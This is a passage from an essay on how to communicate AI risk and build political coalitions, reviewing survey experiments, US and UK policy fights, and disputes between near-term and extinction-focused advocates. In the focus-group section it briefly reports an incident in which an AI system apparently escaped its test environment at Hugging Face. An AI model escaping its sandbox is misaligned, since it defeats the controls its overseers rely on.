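Many people who work on AI's present harms have said talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

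Participants fell into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductory texts about existential threats from AI, one read about immediate risks, one read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that writing style would not explain differences in reaction. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

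The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. "n.s." marks effects not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| Capability of causing existential harm, 1–10 scale | | | +0.31 (n.s.) |
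| Capability of causing immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Capability of causing immediate harm, 1–10 scale | | | +0.14 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

The warnings made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they increased it. The best evidence that the warnings distract from present harms comes from the second study, where concern about those harms fell by 0.42. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the third study. In all groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

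This is a good answer to one objection to the direct approach. But the near-term-first strategy needs reading about bias or job losses to make people worry more about catastrophe, and that doesn't follow. A driver annoyed by a bridge's potholes has no particular reason to suspect that it may collapse, even though someone who hears that it may collapse will probably still care about the potholes.

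Hoes and Gilardi could have tested whether concern about immediate risks spreads to existential ones, as the strategy requires, because one of their groups read only about immediate risks. Their article plots that group's ratings of existential risk but doesn't estimate the effect, since their main hypothesis was about distraction. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate it. The effect may be small, because answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so people don't seem to have a single attitude to "AI risk" that rises or falls as a whole.

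The experiments also don't show whether present harms and catastrophic risks compete for funding, expertise and regulators' attention, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A participant can give every risk a high score, whereas a minister has to choose which bill to introduce. The evidence from governments is mixed. Biden's 2023 order covered both kinds of risk, but Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in 2025 while it continued its work on extreme risks.

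### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest recent case for starting with present harms. They work in or close to AI-risk communication. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI might cause human extinction but think that telling people so is a poor way to build a movement.

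A survey of 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person therefore saw every message a little over three times on average.

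Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

Forcing people to choose avoids the weakness of ratings, but it yields only a ranking. All 18 messages might have moved people, in which case even the lowest-ranked would be worth using, or none might have had much effect. The researchers also didn't measure concern about catastrophic risk before and after people read about jobs or children. The survey therefore shows which subjects are good for starting a conversation about AI, but not whether that conversation will lead people to worry about loss of control.

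Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by three habits of mind: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Research in other fields supports all three, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown directly that these habits explain reactions to AI. The jobs messages succeeded, but focus group participants, who cared a great deal about their jobs, rarely thought of politics as the remedy because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

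The paper relies mainly on law to connect present harms to catastrophic risk. If parents demand action after a chatbot contributes to a child's suicide, lawmakers might require safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later apply to larger dangers. The parents would not need to worry about loss of control for this to work. But someone would have to make sure the law covers more than chatbots, which raises the same problems of drafting and mandates that decided so much in Brussels and Washington. Trippenbach and colleagues say that the wider effect is "not automatic" and that a campaign could stall at age limits or parental controls.

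A British trial produced a similar ranking in March 2026. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. According to the forum post on extinction risk, environmental harms ranked highest on the lab's index, with a score of 100, followed by job losses at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14. The scores are relative, so they don't mean that only 14 per cent of people would act on extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

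The lab set out to help people worried about AI safety, and its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that campaigners and funders could use immediately. The subject that most alarmed people in its research was apparently not the one that most mobilised them. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* suggests, based on the same research, that autonomous weapons could help to build a broader movement. That would support Aguirre's choice of weapons as the rehearsal for AGI, but the ranking doesn't show whether people who join a campaign against armed drones go on to worry about AGI.

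### Testing the sequence

In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious tested the sequence that the strategy depends on. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they react to each part. The researchers expected that they would have to gain credibility by starting with people's current concerns about AI before they could introduce catastrophic risk.

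In the first round, concern about present problems spread only partly to catastrophic risk. After hearing about present problems, participants heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings in the script with this story, and participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering. Most had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

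So for the conservatives, worry about jobs, privacy and children did not make catastrophe believable until they also heard about a real AI system escaping from its test environment. This supports the earlier finding that shocks did more than near-term institutions to move the British and American governments. But it is weak evidence about whether starting with present problems helps, because no group heard about the Hugging Face incident without first hearing about those problems. Hearing about them might have prepared people for the incident, or the incident might have worked just as well alone. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't believe of themselves, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

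*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an earlier study, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI harm. The harms included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Every story increased readers' concern about AI risks, and stories about a single victim did so more than stories with statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one set in the future. A story about one man misidentified by facial recognition can evidently raise a reader's concern about AI in general. But the study did not measure concern about catastrophe separately, so readers may only have become more worried about facial recognition.

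Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Their subject was AI's effect on work. They measured participants' economic beliefs and demand for government action, and recorded whether participants signed real petitions.

No published experiment seems to have tested the whole assumption, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a biased hiring program, about the same program and a new law that bans it, or about something unrelated to AI. They would then ask everyone about loss of control and about a costly measure to prevent it, and repeat the questions some months later. Comparing the groups would show whether concern spreads and whether a law satisfies it. If answers vary by a typical amount, researchers would need roughly 370 people in each group to have a good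 chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Money is probably not the obstacle, since Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for its planned experiments in two countries.

### Small requests before large ones

Psychologists have studied a related question since at least 1966, when Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser of Stanford University showed that people who agree to a small request often become more likely to agree to a large one. They called this the foot-in-the-door technique. In their first experiment, they phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could come to their homes for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. About 22 per cent of women who received only this request agreed, compared with about 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions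 about soap three days earlier.

Their second experiment is more relevant because they changed the subject between requests. One person asked some residents for a small favour. Two weeks later, a different person asked those residents and others to put a big, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns.

| Earlier small request | Share who agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
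| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

Even a petition about litter and scenery nearly tripled agreement to a sign about driving. Freedman and Fraser suspected that the small favour had led people to see themselves as the sort of person who does things for good causes. It need not have made anyone more afraid of traffic accidents, so the result is less encouraging than it looks for someone who hopes to lead people from worrying about chatbots to worrying about loss of control. If the father who signed the chatbot petition reacts in the same way, he will also be more likely to sign petitions for unrelated causes, such as protecting whales.

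The figures come from groups of only about twenty people, and later studies found much smaller effects. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the previous fifteen years of research and found a weak effect on average, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Jerry Burger's 1999 review helped explain the variation. The technique works better if people actually carry out the first request, and it can backfire if the same person immediately makes a larger one. A campaign that collects signatures against biased hiring and immediately asks for a halt to AI development would risk this.

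### Whether worry runs out

Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about climate risk, argued in 2006 that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. In one of her examples, farmers in the Argentine Pampas became less concerned about political risks as they became more concerned about the climate, although nothing suggested that the political risks had fallen.

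The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test. If the pool of worry is finite, fear of the virus should have reduced worry about the climate. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found hardly any sign of this. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and others reported, using data from several countries, that people who worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about climate change. However, attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose. Weber's own later work therefore supports a finite pool of attention better than a finite pool of worry.

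For AI, this suggests that people can fear both a biased algorithm and a runaway one, as Hoes and Gilardi also found, while newspapers and parliaments may still focus on only one. Some people do object that other problems matter more than catastrophic risk. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and 26 per cent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent gave this objection, the most common reason, and they often mentioned climate change. AI's present harms are only some of the problems competing with catastrophic AI risk for attention, and hardly the largest.

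### When a mild measure replaces a stronger one

The best experimental support for the satisfaction prediction comes from climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on a carbon tax, which economists generally consider effective but which costs consumers money. They asked some people whether they would introduce the tax. Others could also choose a green default, which would give households renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, offering the green default cut support for the tax from about 70 per cent to about 55 per cent, even though people could choose both.

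The researchers concluded that the default gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told participants how little the default would achieve, support for the tax recovered and support for the default did not fall. An AI campaigner could do the same by supporting a chatbot law while saying plainly that it will do nothing about loss of control. But that means mentioning loss of control early, which followers of the near-term-first strategy often hope to avoid.

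The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a tax and a green default address the same problem, whereas a law on biased hiring and a law on loss of control address different ones. Voters who see two separate problems have no reason to think the first law makes the second unnecessary, but those who see "AI" as a single problem might. Concern is also most likely to spread among voters who see a single problem, so teaching the public to see bias and catastrophe that way involves a difficult tradeoff, since it also makes it easier for a government to announce that it has solved the problem.

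Public concern can survive a law meant to address it. American concern about nuclear weapons shrank after the test ban, but British concern about children's safety online continued after the Online Safety Act, which the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, did much to bring about. As the forum post recounts, Parliament debated repealing the Act and refused, and the government extended it to AI chatbots after people used Grok to make sexual images. Parents could still see new harms on their children's phones. If the public cannot see loss of control over AI, its concern may shrink as American concern did after the test ban, at least between incidents.

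### Public opinion in late 2026

Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) draws on nationally representative American surveys from 2021 to 2026. Over that time people became more worried about AI harming themselves, other Americans and future people. If worry about present harms and worry about future harms strictly competed, one would have fallen as the other rose. But the joint rise does not prove that worry about the present caused worry about the future, because better models and frightening news could have increased both.

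Unease about AI also affects how people use it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42 per cent of 2,055 British adults polled in June 2026 said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns. Some of them were positive about AI.

Figures on loss of control are less consistent. The forum post cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that public concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, say concern has held steady at around 60 per cent across various polls, including Seismic's own. The two figures probably come from different questions, and the paper is more reliable on Seismic's survey. Both figures predate the break-ins of 2026.

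People can agree that AI is dangerous without treating it as urgent. When Seismic asked roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 to rank important problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In activism, too, PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. By the forum post's count, more than 800 community groups across the United States were organising against data centres.

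Groups opposing data centres could give AI the weight it lacks as a political issue, but most of them are campaigning about water, noise and electricity bills. A company can satisfy them by paying for the power or building elsewhere, and then train the same model. Their campaigns would help efforts to reduce catastrophic risk only if some of the people who joined over electricity bills also began to discuss what the data centre was for.

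Their worry may not need to spread for them to support useful laws. Participants in the Engagious groups backed six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- federal testing of AI systems for risks
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" to turn off a company's AI in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
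- more local control over data centres.

Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government could enforce them. A few focus groups cannot show how the whole country feels, but if the pattern holds more widely, the public in late 2026 no longer needs work on bias or privacy to prepare it for laws on frontier AI. People still lack a reason to put such laws ahead of everything else they want, and conservatives also lack a believable account of how a catastrophe could happen.

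People already interested in the subject may need even less preparation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at Harvard who came to a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate afterwards was a 70 per cent chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment. However, people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

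### Legislators

Nearly all of this research concerns the public, and legislators may respond differently. They have staff, hear from lobbyists and have to consider the political consequences of a vote. They also don't simply follow public opinion. The forum post cites a study of almost 1,800 American policy questions, in which the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The founder argues that this changes once an issue becomes prominent enough to decide elections. Trippenbach and colleagues want to raise AI's ranking among public concerns for the same reason.

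Experiments with people in politics are rare. One of the six carbon tax experiments studied people involved in policymaking, and the green default reduced their support for the tax too, so expertise doesn't seem to protect against false hope. In 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff published a field experiment with more than 7,000 American state legislators. Working with The Future Society, the organisation Moës had represented in Brussels, they sent emails about AI that contained either a story or expert information, then recorded who followed the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did. The experiment tested ways to get legislators' attention and did not examine whether concern about one AI risk spreads to another.

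The careers of individual legislators offer some evidence of the order in which they take up these issues. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are well known for a bill to ban AI companions for minors, which they introduced in October 2025. But they had already proposed a licensing scheme for advanced AI in 2023 and a federal programme to test it for dangers including loss of control in September 2025, so they did not need the chatbot cases to bring them to catastrophic risk. In Britain, more than a hundred parliamentarians have publicly backed AI safety measures after a three-person team from the campaign group ControlAI approached them directly about extinction risk.

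## When the near-term issue turns partisan or its advocates refuse the partnership

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, can work together on chatbots because voters in both parties want to protect children. In 2020, an adviser following the near-term-first strategy would more likely have started with algorithmic bias, which was prominent in the ethics guidelines of the time but later became a partisan issue in the United States. The strategy also needs the cooperation of people who already work on the chosen issue, and some who study bias or digital rights don't want allies whose main worry is extinction.

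### How bias became a party issue

In May 2019 the researcher Joy Buolamwini told a US House committee about her tests of commercial face-analysis programs, which had misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 35 per cent of cases and of lighter-skinned men in less than 1 per cent. The committee's Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, and its senior Republican, Jim Jordan, both wanted limits on face recognition, although Jordan worried mainly about government surveillance. NIST tested such software for racial differences that year under President Trump, who in December 2020 ordered federal agencies to respect civil rights when they used AI.

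By 2024 the parties had moved apart. In their platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance.

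That July he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures users asked for. Federal agencies may now buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only government purchases, allows exceptions for national security, and lets a company meet the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the instructions it gives its model.

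Both parties still say they oppose bias in AI, but they mean different things by it. Suppose a hiring program recommends 50 of 100 male applicants for interview and 30 of 100 female applicants. American employment regulators have long treated a success rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign, and here the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's. A 2024 Colorado law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful results of this kind. Trump objected in a December 2025 White House order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that the law might force models to produce "false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently.

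The disagreement is partly about whether the program's scores are accurate. Equalising the numbers would distort the scores if the men in this group really were better qualified, but the scores were already wrong if the program learned from managers who used to prefer men. Regulators can investigate which is true of a particular program, but doing so without taking sides became harder once one party treated the investigation itself as ideological.

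### Whether catastrophic-risk work suffered by association

The administration's documents treated the two subjects very differently. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on the same day as the order on "woke AI", told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. But it also told the government to test the most capable models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It called for a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems. It would also require institutions with federal research money to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

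The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed the US AI Safety Institute. In it, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but he kept the tests for dangerous capabilities.

Catastrophic-risk work still suffered losses. The duty to report on powerful models ended with the rest of Biden's order, although the platform's two complaints make it hard to tell whether the order's discrimination provisions contributed to its repeal. In February 2025, when NIST was expecting heavy job cuts, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the country could lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. NIST announced in May 2026 that it was restarting a working group on chemical and biological security, so the group must have stopped at some point.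 In the same announcement, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of the group's consortium.

Carvao (2025) saw the institute's new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. He was right about the administration's priorities, but the institute continued testing models. According to NIST, it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

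Loss of control had a less secure place on the agenda than weapons. Lutnick did not include it among the "demonstrable risks" that the institute would study. The Action Plan supported research on controlling AI, but mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. Scientists could do much the same research to prevent loss of control, at least until the armed forces were satisfied with systems that civilians still considered unsafe.

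Some work on bias also continued. NIST is still revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to its website, where the text still lists fairness among the qualities of trustworthy AI. One of the consortium's new groups, which has "Bias Effects" in its name, will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models.

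As in Britain, catastrophic-risk work survived mostly where it was useful to security officials. An adviser known in Washington for work on biological weapons would have kept much of their influence in 2025, while one known only for work on fairness would have lost most of theirs and would have had little to offer on long-term risk.

### Issues that kept support in both parties

Child safety has been the most durable of the alternatives. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. The following month the FTC, by then under Republican control, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots. Even in his December order against state AI laws, Trump said the federal law he wanted should leave state child-safety laws alone.

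The parties agree that AI may be a problem for jobs, but not on what to do about it. In November 2025 Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. The Action Plan also told statistical agencies to study AI's effect on employment and supported retraining. Unions generally want more, including a say in whether an employer introduces AI at all.

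Politicians on both the left and the right have sought limits on new data centres. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, called for a national halt to building them because he wanted to slow the whole AI race. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wanted to let local communities refuse them, and talked more about electricity, water and local control.

An issue can be popular with both parties and still be a poor way to lead governments to address catastrophic risk. Counting layoffs, for example, would not help a regulator learn whether a model deceives its developer.

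### The Senate vote of July 2025

These issues came together in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban to pressure states through federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

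| Opponents of the ban | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican senator from Tennessee | Children online, and musicians whose voices AI can copy |
| Josh Hawley and other Republican critics of technology companies | Children, workers and the right to sue |
| Maria Cantwell and other Democrats | State laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination |
| 17 Republican governors | The states' power to make their own laws |
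| 40 attorneys general from both parties | Their ability to act against deepfakes, scams and other harms |
| Unions and child-safety groups | State rules on AI at work and on chatbots |
| Groups worried about catastrophic risk | State bills on the most capable models |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the ban, and proposed a federal transparency standard for the developers of advanced models.

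Senators opposed the ban less strongly than the 99 votes to remove it suggest. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. A few days earlier, he and Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Critics pointed out that the exemptions would not cover laws placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the day before the vote.

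If that compromise had held, Blackburn would have got much of what she wanted, and the campaigners for laws on catastrophic risk would have got nothing. Their cause was one of the easiest in the coalition to leave out of a deal.

### Attempts to override state laws since then

Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed. Trump then signed the December order. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. According to Westword, state lawmakers of both parties said they would keep passing AI laws anyway.

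The only state law that Trump named in the order was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but he did not protect California's SB 53 on catastrophic risk. The federal law he planned would spare state rules on child safety, data centres and government's own use of AI, with "other topics" left for later. The order also told officials to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information, and told the communications regulator to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state ones. Either instruction could affect a law such as SB 53, which works mainly through disclosure.

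The order also sought to use the FTC's power over deceptive business practices to override state AI laws. Trump asked the agency to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers would force a company to deceive its customers, in which case federal law would override the state's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC voted 2–0 in July 2026 to seek comments on a statement of this kind. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. A power that advisers hoped to extend to new AI risks can evidently also be used to remove existing protections.

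Colorado gave way before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had brought over its law. In May 2026, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

Congress was meanwhile considering a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, in exchange for requiring the leading developers to open their models to scrutiny (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group also criticised it, but for doing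 too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER bill, which followed in July, would override far fewer state rules, mainly those on transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and consumers and regulate businesses that use AI. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. The Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the prospects for her version.

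### What catastrophic-risk measures gained

The 2025 alliance gave supporters of catastrophic-risk laws the time and legal freedom to pass them. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law within six months of the Senate vote, and a ten-year ban would probably have prevented them from taking effect. People concerned about musicians' voices or children's use of chatbots helped make these laws possible without having to agree that AI could cause a catastrophe.

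The alliance was much less useful when politicians started granting exemptions. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise, Trump's order and the FRONTIER bill all protected child safety, but none gave state laws on catastrophic risk the same protection. The FRONTIER bill would stop states from adding duties in the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly cover.

This is a smaller loss than it first appears, because the bill would put federal duties in their place. According to BillTrack50, licensed independent organisations would continually assess whether the largest developers' safety plans were adequate. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. By then, catastrophic risk had supporters in both parties and did not need another issue to attract them. The alliances had been most valuable earlier, when they kept the states free to act.

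### Advocates who refuse the partnership

A popular issue is little use to an adviser if the people who built its support refuse to cooperate. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, gave their reasons for such a refusal in response to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media. But they thought that talk of powerful future minds exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies that were exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to listen to the people most affected by AI systems.

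Many campaigners consider the harm reason enough to act, whatever it may lead to. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticised Trump's December order for advancing AI without protection for communities of colour. A person denied a flat by a biased program needs a remedy, whether or not the law that provides it also helps a regulator prepare for superintelligence.

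Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) doubt that a partnership could be equal (*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch). They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails when one partner judges everything by its effect on the far future. Suppose a hospital would save 10,000 lives, and a research grant would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If ten trillion people might live in the future, the grant saves ten million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the hospital. By that measure, a violation of someone's rights today could hardly ever outweigh a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

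Loi and colleagues object to both parts of this calculation. They argue that the probabilities are experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened, unlike the known odds of a coin toss, and that dignity and justice don't convert into numbers of lives. They suggest that human rights abuses might also lead to a catastrophe by weakening democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They admit that research is needed to show how far long-term thinkers neglect such routes to catastrophe.

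Much of this argument applies only to people whose concern depends on the far future. About eight billion people are alive today, so even a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies soon amounts to 80 million deaths on average. But the 1 per cent is a guess, and a large expected benefit doesn't show that it is right to sacrifice someone's rights.

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, raises a different objection in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024). The paper criticises long-term thinkers for refusing to follow the usual practice of discounting the future, which means giving less weight to later costs and benefits. It argues that their focus on one unlikely danger leaves them unable to weigh competing goals, and could deprive society of the help AI might give with climate change, pandemics and education.

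Discounting shrinks distant harms far more than near ones. At an illustrative rate of 3 per cent a year, a harm 200 years away counts for less than a three-hundredth of the same harm today, while one five years away counts for 86 per cent. CEPS also claimed that long-term thinkers wanted "the opposite" of the AI Act's concrete rules, although the Future of Life Institute had spent years asking for more such rules.

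CEPS wants a fuller calculation of costs and benefits, while AlgorithmWatch distrusts such calculations. An adviser who won over CEPS by stressing AI's benefits could easily alienate AlgorithmWatch.

### Whether talk of extinction serves companies

Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient danger for AI companies to worry about. The companies keep their profits if their systems remain controllable, and if everyone dies, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, they can fund safety research and appear responsible without paying for the harms they cause now.

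The White House accord of September 2026 supports this view, since it was voluntary and left out bias and privacy. But companies have been much less comfortable with binding laws on catastrophic risk. In November 2025 a political fund whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Talk of extinction may suit companies only while it leads to research and promises rather than duties and fines.

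### Being used as a means

Campaigners also have practical reasons to worry about being used. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research, and point out that its fellow in Senator Heinrich's office arrived in 2022, before the majority leader chose the senator to help lead the Senate's work on AI. The timing doesn't prove that the fellow changed the senator's views, but a smaller organisation may face this kind of money and access when a much richer partner disagrees with it about priorities.

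Suppose a union and a group worried about losing control of AI campaign together for a law on independent audits. After two years, the government offers to start audits of the most capable models immediately if audits of workplace software can wait. If the group worried about control accepts, the union will have spent two years helping it get the audits it wanted while the union's own are postponed. The EU delayed its rules on hiring software while its rules for the most capable models went ahead, which is similar enough to make a union's suspicion of such a partnership reasonable.

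The two groups could avoid much of the trouble by stating their aims at the start and agreeing to reject any offer that helped only one of them. People often use each other's help without resentment when they know the terms. An adviser who hides the long-term aim can't make such an agreement, because the partner doesn't know what to ask for.

### Replies and working alliances

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby argues that governments don't have to choose between existential and near-term risks. She is concerned about the use of AI in nuclear command and in making biological weapons, as well as biased policing and sexual deepfakes. She wants the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly poorer countries, to discuss both kinds of risk, since richer countries have dominated the talks so far. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments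 support her argument on public concern. Her argument is weaker for regulators, which have too few staff to pursue every case.

Cooperation has worked best when both sides had something specific to defend. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members were fighting over digital copies of themselves, supported California's bill on catastrophic risk, which the governor vetoed. EPIC works mainly on privacy, but its case against federal interference also helps protect SB 53. AlgorithmWatch is willing to borrow forecasting and other systematic methods from people who study long-term risk, provided that a wide range of people have a say in the method and that decisions don't rest on the numbers alone. It is already developing assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights that compare risks systematically.

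## The alternative of raising catastrophic risk openly

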